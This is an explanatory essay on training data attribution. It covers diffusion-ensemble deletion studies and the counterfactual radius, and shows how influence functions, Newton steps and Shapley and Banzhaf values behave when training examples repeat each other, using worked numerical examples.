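Dai and Gifford avoid this with a "diffusion ensemble", a group of diffusion models trained separately on different but overlapping parts of the data. The ensemble averages its members' predictions at every step. To delete a source, the researchers switch off every member that trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same noise and prompt, if there is one. The remaining members did not train on the source, so none of its influence is left.

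Deleting one source must not delete any others. Suppose there are four members and each source goes to exactly two of them. There are six possible pairs, so six sources can each have their own. To delete the source that went to members 1 and 2, we switch off those two. Every other source went to member 3, member 4 or both, so at least one remaining member has seen it. The number of combinations grows very quickly as members are added. If there are 22 members and each source goes to 11 of them, there are 705,432 combinations, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), the preprint that preceded the study, used ensembles of 22 or 24 members that each saw about half the data. An earlier paper, *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), proposed using such ensembles to identify influential training examples.

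The ensembles' pictures were about as good as those of ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data, though blurrier when the training set was small. But switching off half an ensemble also removes what those members learned from other sources, so a large change in a picture is hard to interpret. A small change is stronger evidence that the picture didn't depend on the deleted source, because it stayed much the same without that source and half the model.

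### The counterfactual radius

For a generated picture y, let y₋ᵢ be the picture that the ensemble makes from the same noise after the deletion of source i, and let d be a measure of the distance between two pictures. The counterfactual radius is

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, y₋ᵢ),

the largest change that any single deletion makes. If the radius is small, every source has a small leave-one-out effect on that picture. Dai and Gifford relied mainly on two distances. Pixel distance compares the pictures point by point, while semantic distance compares numerical summaries of their content from OpenCLIP, a network that places pictures with similar content close together.

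They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and paintings, and measured the radius of 25 to 100 generated pictures per ensemble. The mean radius falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to N⁻ᵃ for N training images and some positive number a. Training set size accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the mean radius for pixel distance and 59% for semantic distance (the R² of each fit). Some scatter is unsurprising, because the collections differ in much besides size. The decline is also steeper than it looks, because a larger training set offers more deletions to choose from, and the maximum of more random changes would tend to be larger.

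In their preprint, Dai and Gifford extend the trend to 100 million images and predict a radius too small for anyone to see. The prediction is speculative because their largest training set was about 600 times smaller.

In 16 of the 24 ensembles, a source was a single image. In six it was all the photographs of one person, and in two it was everything by one artist. For each kind of source, the radius was smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. The evidence is weakest for artists, because it comes from just two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 faces in artworks by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 artworks of many kinds. These training sets differ in subject matter as well as size, so either could explain the difference in radius.

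Dai and Gifford also tested other explanations for the decline, and the radius still fell in every test below. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training set size had no effect. They don't measure the size of the decline.

| Possible objection | Test | Training images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off members is a poor substitute for retraining | Train 1,282 separate models | 256 and 1,024 digits | below 10⁻⁴ |
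| Models that follow prompts may behave differently | Generate faces from text prompts | 712 to 162,770 faces | below 10⁻²¹ |
| One deletion removes a smaller share of a larger set | Split the data into 96 parts and delete one part | 256 to 8,192 digits | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Models saw each image fewer times in larger sets | Use the same number of passes over the data | 10,627 and 162,770 faces | below 10⁻¹² (pixel), below 0.002 (semantic) |

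The 1,282 models are the most direct check, because they involve no ensemble. Two learned from the full sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, and each of the other 1,280 learned from one of these sets with one digit missing. This check supports the method, but it covers only one simple kind of picture and uses training sets far smaller than the largest ones.

The preprint contains a similar comparison with 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, the researchers listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose deletion changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures when the researchers deleted images by switching off members, and for 283 when they deleted them by retraining. About 159 would be expected by chance. The two deletion methods therefore behave similarly overall, but this does not show that they pick out the same images.

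A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixels can take any value, because the slightest disturbance changes something. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about 0.4%) came out identical after every deletion. According to the preprint, they had randomly sorted 59,984 training images into 190 sources, so each deletion removed about 316 images. But each deletion also switched off only about a tenth of the ensemble instead of half, which makes an unchanged picture more likely. The evidence that completely unattributable pictures exist is therefore limited to a few tiny black-and-white digits. For colour pictures, the study shows only that the changes are small.

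### When the closest match is not the source

Nearest-neighbour matching is a simple method that traces a generated picture to the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford checked these matches by deleting the matched image and generating the picture again. If the new picture still looks most like the deleted image, the resemblance did not depend on the model having seen that image.

One picture from the ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks looked most like *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Deleting all of Campin's work from the training data produced a clearly different picture. A picture from the ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks looked most like a landscape by Thomas Jones, and deleting all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged.

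The false attribution rate estimates how often nearest-neighbour matches are wrong in this sense. Let p₁ be the share of pictures whose match stays the same after the deletion of the matched source. Some matches would have changed anyway, simply because switching off members disturbs the picture. To allow for this, the researchers also delete a random unmatched source and let p₂ be the share of matches that stay the same. If wrong matches and disturbances are independent, p₁ is approximately the probability of a wrong match multiplied by p₂. The false attribution rate is therefore

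p₁ / p₂,

with a maximum of 1. If 45% of matches survive the deletion of the matched source and 90% survive the deletion of a random one, the rate is 50%.

The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost without interruption in two series of ensembles, one for digits and one for clothing. The preprint's results are consistent with this trend. As training sets grew, the effect of deleting the most similar-looking source became closer to the effect of deleting a random one.

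This is good evidence that resemblance does not establish dependence, but "false" is misleading for some of the matches. Suppose a model reproduces a painting after training on two scans of it from different sources. Deleting either scan alone leaves the reproduction intact, so the match counts as false even though the model learned the painting from these scans. A match can also count as false when deleting the training image changes the output, but not enough to make another image the closest match. The false attribution rate therefore includes redundant causes and partial effects as well as coincidental resemblance.

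### From "no single source" to "no source"

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. If the same is true of every other piece, he argues, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. In their preprint, Dai and Gifford call each unchanged picture a "certificate of non-attributability", because it shows that the model didn't need the deleted source.

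The certificate does show that, but each of the ten harmful documents would receive one too. The certificates cannot be combined, because each one assumes the other sources are still there. For example, the certificate for document 1 depends on documents 2 to 10, and the certificate for document 2 depends on document 1.

The study defines attribution by a but-for test, citing Lewis's 1973 paper. Under NESS, the answer would depend on the minimal sufficient sets, and under Halpern's 2015 definition, on the minimal deletion sets. Nobody has identified either kind of set for a generated picture. A picture that is unattributable in Dai and Gifford's sense could therefore have thousands of causes, or one cause with thousands of parts.

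Dai and Gifford say that their study concerns single sources and does not rule out attribution to groups. They point out that one can always attribute a picture correctly to the whole training set, and that any more useful grouping would have to be coarser than individual people or artists. It might have to be much coarser, because even two groups can be too many. If we divide the ten documents into two groups of five, deleting either group leaves enough documents for the behaviour, so neither group alone is responsible.

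Dai and Gifford acknowledge that models trained on about a billion images can produce near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million, and that even a very large model may generate some attributable pictures. Their study therefore doesn't support some broader descriptions of its results, such as the report in Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* that even when outputs look exactly like an artist's work, removing that work leaves them the same.

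Deleting an artist's work also leaves behind whatever other people made from it. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, considers a dataset without any of David Hockney's paintings. Dai calls the case speculative but says a model could still generate something resembling *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained. Yavuz gives parodies as an example of such traces. Like the nine rewrites of a harmful page, the parodies would not exist without the original. A small radius for Hockney would therefore not show that his work had no influence on the generated picture.

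The legal argument has a similar problem. Proving copyright infringement requires showing that the copier had access to the work, and Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability ostensibly refutes this. But a model that could have produced the same output without a painting may still have trained on it. Dai notes the irony that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". This seems a strong reason not to use the test to assign responsibility, because a developer could prevent it from finding any source responsible by adding more sources like it.

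### Redundancy or dilution?

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features that matter to a model occur redundantly throughout its training data, so when one source is missing, the others supply the same features. They do not test two predictions that follow from this conjecture: removing duplicates should make pictures easier to attribute, and attribution should also decay in other kinds of models, because the redundancy is in the data.

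A shrinking radius doesn't by itself favour redundancy over dilution. If each of N images contributed an equal share of a picture, deleting one would have an effect proportional to 1/N, which is also a power law.

The test with 96 parts is more informative. Each deletion removed 1/96 of the data, which was about 3 images from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192. If an effect's strength were proportional to the share of the data present, as in the diluted version of the ten documents, each deletion would remove 1/96 of the effect whatever the size of the training set. But the radius fell as the training set grew, which counts against this simple form of dilution.

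But the researchers chose the parts at random, and a large random part closely resembles the rest of the data. The average height of a crowd behaves the same way. Everyone counts equally, but removing a random 1% of a large crowd hardly changes the average, because those people have almost the same average height as the others. The typical change is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the size of the crowd, so it is about 5.7 times smaller for 8,192 people than for 256. The rest of the crowd substitutes for the missing people only in the weak sense that one random sample can replace another. The test therefore can't show whether a particular picture of the sea depends on a few hundred seascapes.

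Part of the decline may also have a more mundane cause. As training sets grow, the outputs of an ensemble's members may become more similar, so switching off half of the members would change the result less, whatever data they were trained on. The 1,282 retrained models suggest that this is not the whole explanation, but they cover only digits and only up to 1,024 images.

Deleting larger and larger groups of related images would distinguish redundancy from dilution, but the ensembles are poorly suited to this. In the four-member example, one source went to members 1 and 2 and another went to members 3 and 4, so deleting both leaves no model. In an ensemble of 22 where each member saw half the data, deleting two unrelated sources leaves about a quarter of the members, and deleting eight leaves less than one-tenth of a member on average. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the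 groups before training and treat each as one source. The preprint lists the lack of joint deletions as a limitation.

### Effects hidden by random variation

When researchers delete a source and retrain, part of any difference between the models comes from chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". The paper treats training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and examines how deleting an example changes that distribution.

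In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete. They used calculus to estimate how deleting single examples would change its predictions, then retrained it without each of those examples. For individual training runs, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes was close to zero. When they averaged the results over hundreds of random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data, the correlation approached 90%. Noise in the individual runs had hidden the information in the estimates.

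One can often manage with fewer runs by pairing them, so that the models with and without the example share a seed. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and ρ is the correlation between the two models in a pair, the variance of their difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the true effect is 0.001. With independent seeds, ρ is 0, and reducing the standard error to the size of the effect takes 20,000 pairs. If pairing raises ρ to 0.99, it takes 200.

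*LoRIF* used this kind of pairing with 2,550 models. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on all 1,024 text sequences, and 50 copies that each lacked one sequence. Within a seed, all the copies started with the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. They then averaged each removed sequence's effect on the model's loss over the 50 seeds and compared the averages with influence scores. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF's scores and 0.365 for those of an older method, LoGRA. If the measured effects had been only noise, both correlations should have been close to zero, so at least some single sequences had real effects. The correlations could be modest because of errors in the scores, noise that remained after 50 seeds, or both.

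"Just noisy" is a good description of dilution but not of full redundancy, where the average effect is exactly zero.

A source with no effect on the average can still affect how much the results vary. Suppose a model scores 0.5 in every run with an example, but without it scores 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, so the average is still 0.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified handwritten digits whose deletion greatly changed the variance of a model's output but changed the mean only slightly, and confirmed this by retraining. They also ranked random subsets of the training data by their effects on the mean and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for the digits, about as much as unrelated rankings would. An auditor who defines v(S) as an average would miss the effects on variance.

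### Language models

According to MIT, it is an open question whether attribution also decays in large language models. It should if Dai and Gifford's conjecture is right, because text collections are also highly redundant. The decay might be stronger in more capable models, since they treat a text and its translation as more alike. The single-deletion results from *LoRIF* neither confirm nor contradict this, because they come from only 1,024 sequences, and at that size single deletions still have comparatively large effects on image models.

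*LoRIF* also describes deleting groups of passages, instead of single passages, from a larger training set of 232,585. For each of ten test passages, the researchers removed the training passages with the highest influence scores and retrained GPT-2 small three times. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Removing 128 passages, about 0.06% of the data, raised perplexity by 0.87 on average. Removing 1% raised it by 2.9 and removing 25% raised it by 13.1, while removing the 25% with the lowest scores lowered it by 4.2. Shorter training accounts for part of these changes, because the models with less data also took fewer training steps.

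Even in a training set this large, a small group of passages selected for their relevance to an output can therefore affect that output. The researchers did not delete the 128 passages one at a time, so the experiment does not show whether each passage had a small effect or whether they mattered only together.

A version of Dai and Gifford's study for language models would also need a definition of a change in the output. If a model always chooses the most probable next token, a deletion can shift its probabilities slightly without changing any words. The counterfactual radius of the text would then be zero, even if the behaviour were diluted and every document had a small effect on the probabilities. Unchanged text would be weak evidence of redundancy unless the probabilities also stayed the same.

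## Influence functions when training examples repeat each other

Influence functions estimate an example's leave-one-out effect by extrapolating from a slight change in its weight to its removal. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. The estimates are good for single examples in simple models. Researchers usually score a group by adding up its members' scores, but the total can be badly wrong when the examples are similar. For ten identical examples, it is too small by a factor of eleven.

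### From an example's weight to a change in behaviour

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise a total loss, which is the sum of a loss ℓⱼ(θ) for each example j and possibly a penalty on large parameters. Let θ(w) be the parameters that minimise this total when the loss of one example i is multiplied by a weight w. Then θ(1) = θ̂, and θ(0) gives the parameters from training without example i.

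At a minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. This must stay true as w changes, so the parameters have to move to restore the balance. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition at w = 1 gives

Hθ′(1) + gᵢ = 0, and therefore θ′(1) = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The Hessian describes how strongly the training data constrain the parameters in each direction. In directions where the constraint is strong, multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the shift small.

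Removing the example takes w from 1 to 0. If the parameters moved at the same rate all the way, they would shift by H⁻¹gᵢ. If the behaviour is a smooth function f(θ), its gradient ∇f converts this shift into a change in behaviour. The influence score is the estimated drop in the behaviour when the example is removed:

score of i = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

A positive score means the example reinforces the behaviour. Some papers use other conventions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) scores the rise in test loss when an example gets more weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example.

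The derivation approximates the parameters as a linear function of the weight, and the behaviour as a linear function of the parameters. It also requires training to have reached a minimum where H is invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets this requirement because its loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

### What the scores estimate in a neural network

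The influence function formula assumes that training reached the only minimum of the loss. Neural networks usually don't meet this condition, because they have many minima and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that H, the Hessian of the training loss, may then have no usable inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. Researchers therefore replace H with a damped Gauss–Newton Hessian. This matrix is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters, and a small positive number λ is added to each diagonal entry to guarantee an inverse. For a model with a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to invert directly, so programs approximate the result. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped matrix on language models.

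These changes make the calculation possible, but they also change what it estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues divided the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the formula describes an adjustment to the finished model. In a network with many minima, the two can end in different places.
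- Proximity gap: damping penalises moving away from the finished parameters, which retraining does not do.
- Non-convergence gap: if training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing example.
- Linearization error: the true response to a change in weight is curved, and the formula follows a straight line.
- Solver error: the program only approximates the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient.

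The first three were the largest in every neural network they tested. Bae and colleagues call them gaps rather than errors because they arise from answering a different question. The question that influence functions do answer is what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of example i from N examples, it is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θˢ) − (1/N) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

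where θˢ are the parameters at the end of training. Dⱼ measures how far the prediction for example j has moved from the finished model's prediction. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two. In words, the PBRF pushes the finished model to do worse on example i while keeping its parameters and all its training predictions close to what they were.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the real ones. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, although the rank correlation was only 0.52 for one network. Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each deletion, so random variation of the kind that Mlodozeniec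 and colleagues averaged out may explain part of the mismatch with retraining.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not "fragile", as earlier critics had argued, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the PBRF is less useful for finding where a behaviour came from. An investigator wants to know how the model would have turned out if it had never trained on a document, whereas the PBRF describes the effect of pushing a trained model away from that document. The PBRF also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If the document has nine copies, the term that preserves the model's predictions also preserves what the model learned from those copies.

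### Ten copies of one example

A model with a single parameter shows what happens to copies. The model predicts θx for an input x. Its training set holds ten identical examples, each with input x = 1 and correct answer y = 1. Each has the loss (1 − θ)²/2, and there is a ridge penalty of θ²/2, which pulls θ towards zero. The total loss is

10 × (1 − θ)²/2 + θ²/2,

and setting its derivative to zero gives θ̂ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Let the behaviour be θ itself, the model's output for x = 1.

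The gradient of each example's loss is −(1 − 10/11) = −1/11. The second derivative of the total is 10 + 1 = 11. Each influence score is therefore 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121, or about 0.0083. Retraining on nine copies gives θ = 9/10, a drop of 1/110, or about 0.0091, so the estimate for removing one copy is only 9% too low.

The ten scores sum to 10/121, or about 0.083. But removing all ten examples leaves only the penalty, so θ falls to 0. The true drop is 0.909, eleven times the estimate. In general, removing k copies lowers θ by k/(11(11 − k)), while their scores sum to k/121.

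| Copies removed | Sum of influence scores | True drop in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.242 |
| 9 | 0.074 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.909 |

Each score is small for two reasons. The other nine copies have already brought the output close to 1, so there is little error left for the tenth to correct. The copies also raise the second derivative to 11, so removing one moves θ only slightly. Removing all ten leaves only the penalty, and the second derivative falls to 1, but the formula still uses 11.

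Estimating each example's effect more accurately would hardly help. The exact leave-one-out effects sum to 10/110, or 0.091, which is still ten times too small. Adding the effects up therefore accounts for a factor of ten in the elevenfold error, and estimating them accounts for only a factor of 1.1. The error also grows with the number of copies. With n copies, the influence scores sum to a value that is too small by a factor of n + 1, so the scores of a thousand copies sum to about 0.001, although together the copies raise θ by 0.999.

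Starting from an empty training set reverses the error. There, θ = 0, the second derivative is 1 and each copy's gradient is −1, so the formula predicts that each copy will raise θ by 1. The predictions for all ten copies sum to 10, but adding them all raises θ by only 0.909, so the sum is eleven times too large.

In the five-part breakdown, all of the error here is linearization error, because the model has one minimum, training reaches it exactly, and the calculation needs neither damping nor an approximate solver. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error was small when they removed single examples but rose sharply as they removed more of the data, so their reassuring results for single deletions don't carry over to groups.

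### Checking the axioms

Influence scores satisfy linearity, because the score for a sum of two behaviours is the sum of their scores. Identical examples always get equal scores, since they have the same gradient. The scores don't satisfy efficiency, because in the ridge example they sum to 0.083 rather than to the whole effect of the data, which is 0.909.

The null player and symmetry axioms hold in ordinary cases like this one, but not always. They concern only what happens when examples are wholly present or absent, while an influence score depends on the slope at full weight. Suppose the training set has one copy of the example, so that θ is 1/2 with it and 0 without it, and let the behaviour be θ(1/2 − θ). The behaviour is 0 in both cases, so the example is a null player. But as its weight grows from 0 to 1, the behaviour rises and then falls back to 0. The slope at full weight is −1/8,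 which is the example's score. A blank example with x = 0 gets a score of 0, even though the two are interchangeable under the symmetry axiom.

In practice, the more serious mistake is to conclude from a score near zero that an example did nothing. A blank example does nothing and scores exactly 0, while one of a thousand copies scores about one millionth, and any approximation error would hide that difference.

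*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK, a fast attribution method that treats the network as linear near its finished parameters and compresses the gradients by random projection. For models with fewer parameters than training examples, Tong, Zou and colleagues prove that both approximations can cause large errors and change the exact ranking of examples, but that highly influential examples stay separate from weakly influential ones. Redundant copies have weak individual effects, so even a perfectly accurate version of TRAK would put them in the weak group.

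### Good rankings and wrong sizes

Summed influence scores can be far from the right size, as in the elevenfold error, and still correlate well with the effects of removing groups of training examples. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues found that this correlation was surprisingly strong for many kinds of groups.

In the table of ten copies, the estimates are also much too small but rank the rows perfectly. The ranking may be enough if one only wants to know which of several groups matters most.

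Summed influence can rank groups wrongly when they differ in redundancy. Suppose the model has a second parameter with its own ridge penalty, and one example that affects only that parameter, again with input 1 and correct answer 1. Let the behaviour be the sum of the two parameters. The lone example has an influence score of 0.25, and removing it lowers the behaviour by 0.5. The ten copies have a summed score of 0.083, and removing them lowers it by 0.909. Summed influence therefore ranks the lone example well above the ten copies, although removing the copies has almost twice the effect. Koh and colleagues warn that the strong correlation between summed influence and actual effect need not hold in general, and show that it arises only in certain settings.

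Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group's summed score can be near zero either because all its members have weak effects or because strong effects cancel out. They took random groups, each a tenth of a digit dataset, and split each group into two clusters. In one group, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits.

### Updating the Hessian

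The formula goes wrong because it uses the old Hessian, so an obvious fix is to recompute the Hessian without the group. This is called a Newton step, after Newton's method for finding a minimum. For the ten copies, the gradients sum to −10/11 and the remaining second derivative is 1, so the estimated drop is 10/11, which is exactly right. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that a Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

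They also prove that Newton steps are much more accurate than influence functions for a type of logistic regression when the model has many more parameters than there are examples to remove. The proof assumes independent random data and groups much smaller than the square root of the training set's size, so it doesn't cover large groups or training sets full of copies. The main drawback of Newton steps is the extra computation, because each group needs a new inverse Hessian, while influence functions can use the same one for every group.

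Rubinstein and Hopkins also study compromises that take less computation. The "rescaled" influence function adds up a separate Newton step for each example. For the ten copies, each step gives the exact leave-one-out effect, but the sum is still only a tenth of the true effect of removing all ten. The "doubly rescaled" version multiplies this sum by n/(n − k) when k of n examples are removed. With five copies removed, it estimates a drop of 0.091, which is closer to the true drop of 0.076 than the 0.041 from ordinary influence functions. It is undefined when all ten are removed, because n − k is then zero.

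Choi and colleagues try another compromise, keeping the directions of movement that the influence function gives for each cluster but using the group's own curvature to decide how far to move in each direction. For the ten copies, a single cluster is enough for the exact answer. In their experiments, the correction explained more of the variation in the effects of removing examples for all three models. However, they removed random groups, which seldom include every example that teaches a particular lesson, and they measured accuracy against the PBRF rather than against retraining.

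### Counting interactions between pairs

Heo and colleagues designed their interaction-aware influence function to take account of whether the examples in a group are redundant or complement each other. It keeps the old estimate of the parameter shift but follows the curve of the target, the quantity whose change one wants to predict, instead of a straight line. Let sᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ be the estimated shift from removing example i, let s be the sum of these shifts over the group, and let F be the matrix of second derivatives of the target f. The estimated change in f is

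∇fᵀs + ½sᵀFs.

The first term is the usual sum of influences (with the sign for removal). The second is a sum over pairs, ½ΣᵢΣⱼ sᵢᵀFsⱼ. When the target curves upwards in every direction, a pair adds a positive amount if removing one example would move the model in a similar direction to removing the other, and a negative amount if the two removals would move it in opposing directions. In classification, similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they mark the boundary between the classes.

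Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on digits to a small image network. For each combination, they formed 50 groups of examples that the model treated alike, usually with 400 examples per group, and retrained from scratch without each group. In all six cases, the new estimate had a higher rank correlation with the actual change in test loss than summed influence did, by as much as 0.67. On the harder combinations, the correlation for summed influence was near zero.

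The correction also helped in choosing data. A language model with eight billion parameters was fine-tuned on 5% of about 270,000 examples. Picking the examples with the highest individual influence, which ignores redundancy, gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, lower than the 63.0 from picking at random. Accounting for interactions between examples gave 66.9.

This is good evidence that pairwise interactions matter, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. For the ten copies, take the target to be the loss (1 − θ)²/2 on a test example identical to them. Its slope at θ̂ is −1/11 and the summed shift is −10/121, so the first term, their product, is 0.0075. The second term is half the square of the shift, or 0.0034. Together they give an estimated rise in loss of 0.0109 from removing all ten copies, but the true rise is 0.496, about 45 times as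 large.

All of the error comes from the old estimate of the shift, which the method does not change, and none from the new term. The target is quadratic, so the formula would give exactly 0.496 if s were the true shift of −10/11. Starting from an empty training set, the correction makes the prediction worse. The estimated shift is +10, far beyond the correct answer of 1, so the formula predicts that adding ten helpful examples will raise the loss by 40.

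### Correcting the parameter shift instead

An earlier correction, in Basu, You and Feizi's *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), addresses the shift itself. It expands the parameters to second order in the group's weight, so the estimate can change nonlinearly as that weight falls to zero. It also gives the remaining examples more weight to make up for the missing ones. This adds a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the data removed, so the formula is undefined when all ten copies are removed and p = 1.

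Without that reweighting, the same expansion can be worked out for the ten copies. The true drop in θ is the sum of an infinite series,

(10/121) × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …).

The influence function keeps only the first term, so it estimates the drop as 0.083. A second-order correction keeps the first two terms and gives 0.158. Each further term is only slightly smaller than the one before, so it takes 25 terms to reach 90% of the true drop.

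| Method | Estimated rise in loss from removing all ten copies |
|---|---|
| Sum of influences | 0.0075 |
| Sum plus pairwise interactions | 0.0109 |
| Second-order parameter shift | 0.0143 |
| Both corrections | 0.0268 |
| Retraining | 0.4959 |

On this example, correcting the parameter shift helps slightly more than adding interactions. The correction also worked well in logistic regression on real data. When Basu and colleagues removed half of a digit dataset, its correlation with retraining was more than 55% higher than that of summed influence. In a small neural network, however, both methods underestimated the effects of removal and had no significant correlation with them. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because, in a network with many minima, the trained parameters may not change smoothly as the weights on training examples change, whereas the test loss is a smooth function of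 the parameters. In their experiments, the older correction was unstable, and adding it to their own either changed little or made the results much worse.

### A threshold beyond the reach of the slope

The ridge example can also model the case of the ten harmful documents. Suppose the model shows a harmful behaviour whenever θ is at least 0.7. With m copies, θ is m/(m + 1), which is 0.67 for two copies and 0.75 for three. Any three of the ten documents are therefore enough to produce the behaviour.

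At θ̂ = 0.909 the behaviour is fully on, and a small change in θ does not affect it. The behaviour's slope and curvature with respect to θ are both zero there, so every influence score and every pairwise interaction is zero. Higher-order terms would be zero too.

One could instead estimate the new θ and check whether it is still above 0.7. After removing all ten copies, the estimate is 0.826 with summed influences and 0.751 with the second-order shift. Both imply that the model would still behave harmfully with no harmful examples in its training set. A Newton step correctly gives 0.75 after seven removals and 0.67 after eight, but this is because the loss here is exactly quadratic, unlike a neural network's. Someone must also first choose which eight examples to remove, and the individual scores can't be used to choose them because they are all zero.

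## Shapley and Banzhaf values when training examples repeat each other

Leave-one-out effects and influence functions both start from the full training set, where nine other harmful documents can replace any one that is removed. Shapley and Banzhaf values also count what a document adds to smaller training sets, including those without its substitutes. In the ten-document example, each harmful document gets a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.07, while every harmless document gets 0. The scores are no longer all zero, but their size is harder to interpret than it looks, and data suppliers can change it by submitting copies.

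### Averaging over smaller training sets

For n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources. The factor with the factorials is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So if we add the sources one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in the behaviour when source i arrives.

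The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every set S the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

This is the average change from adding source i when a coin toss decides whether each of the other sources is present.

In the ten-document case, the behaviour switches on when the third harmful document is added. If the documents are added in random order, each is equally likely to be third, so each has a Shapley value of 1/10. A document's Banzhaf value is the share of the 512 possible combinations of the other nine in which adding it switches the behaviour on. This happens only in the 36 combinations that contain exactly two documents, so each document scores 36/512, or about 0.07. The ten scores sum to about 0.70 rather than 1, which violates the efficiency axiom.

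The two values diverge as the number of harmful documents changes, even if any three are always enough.

| Harmful documents | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

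With twenty documents, the Banzhaf value has nearly the same problem as the leave-one-out effect. A random half of the corpus almost always contains at least three of the other nineteen, so adding one more rarely matters. With a thousand documents, the score is effectively zero.

The Shapley value does not collapse in this way because it gives the same total weight to every size of training set. But this makes the score depend on how a model would behave if it had trained on a tiny fraction of its data. If a thousand harmful documents are scattered randomly through a corpus, the third one appears, on average, after only 0.3% of the corpus. A language model trained on so little text might be unable to give coherent advice of any kind, so its behaviour would be a poor guide to what the documents did in the full training run.

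Exact calculation is also infeasible for real corpora because it requires v(S) for every subset. A corpus of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets, so even ten documents require 1,024 values. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders or estimate contributions during a single run, as in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*.

### Why only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The proof breaks a utility function into simple pieces, one for each group of sources T. The piece for T equals 1 if the training set contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Sources outside T never affect this piece, so the null player axiom gives them 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores sum to 1. Each member therefore scores 1/|T|. Any utility function that is 0 without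 data is a weighted sum of such pieces in exactly one way, so linearity determines all of its scores.

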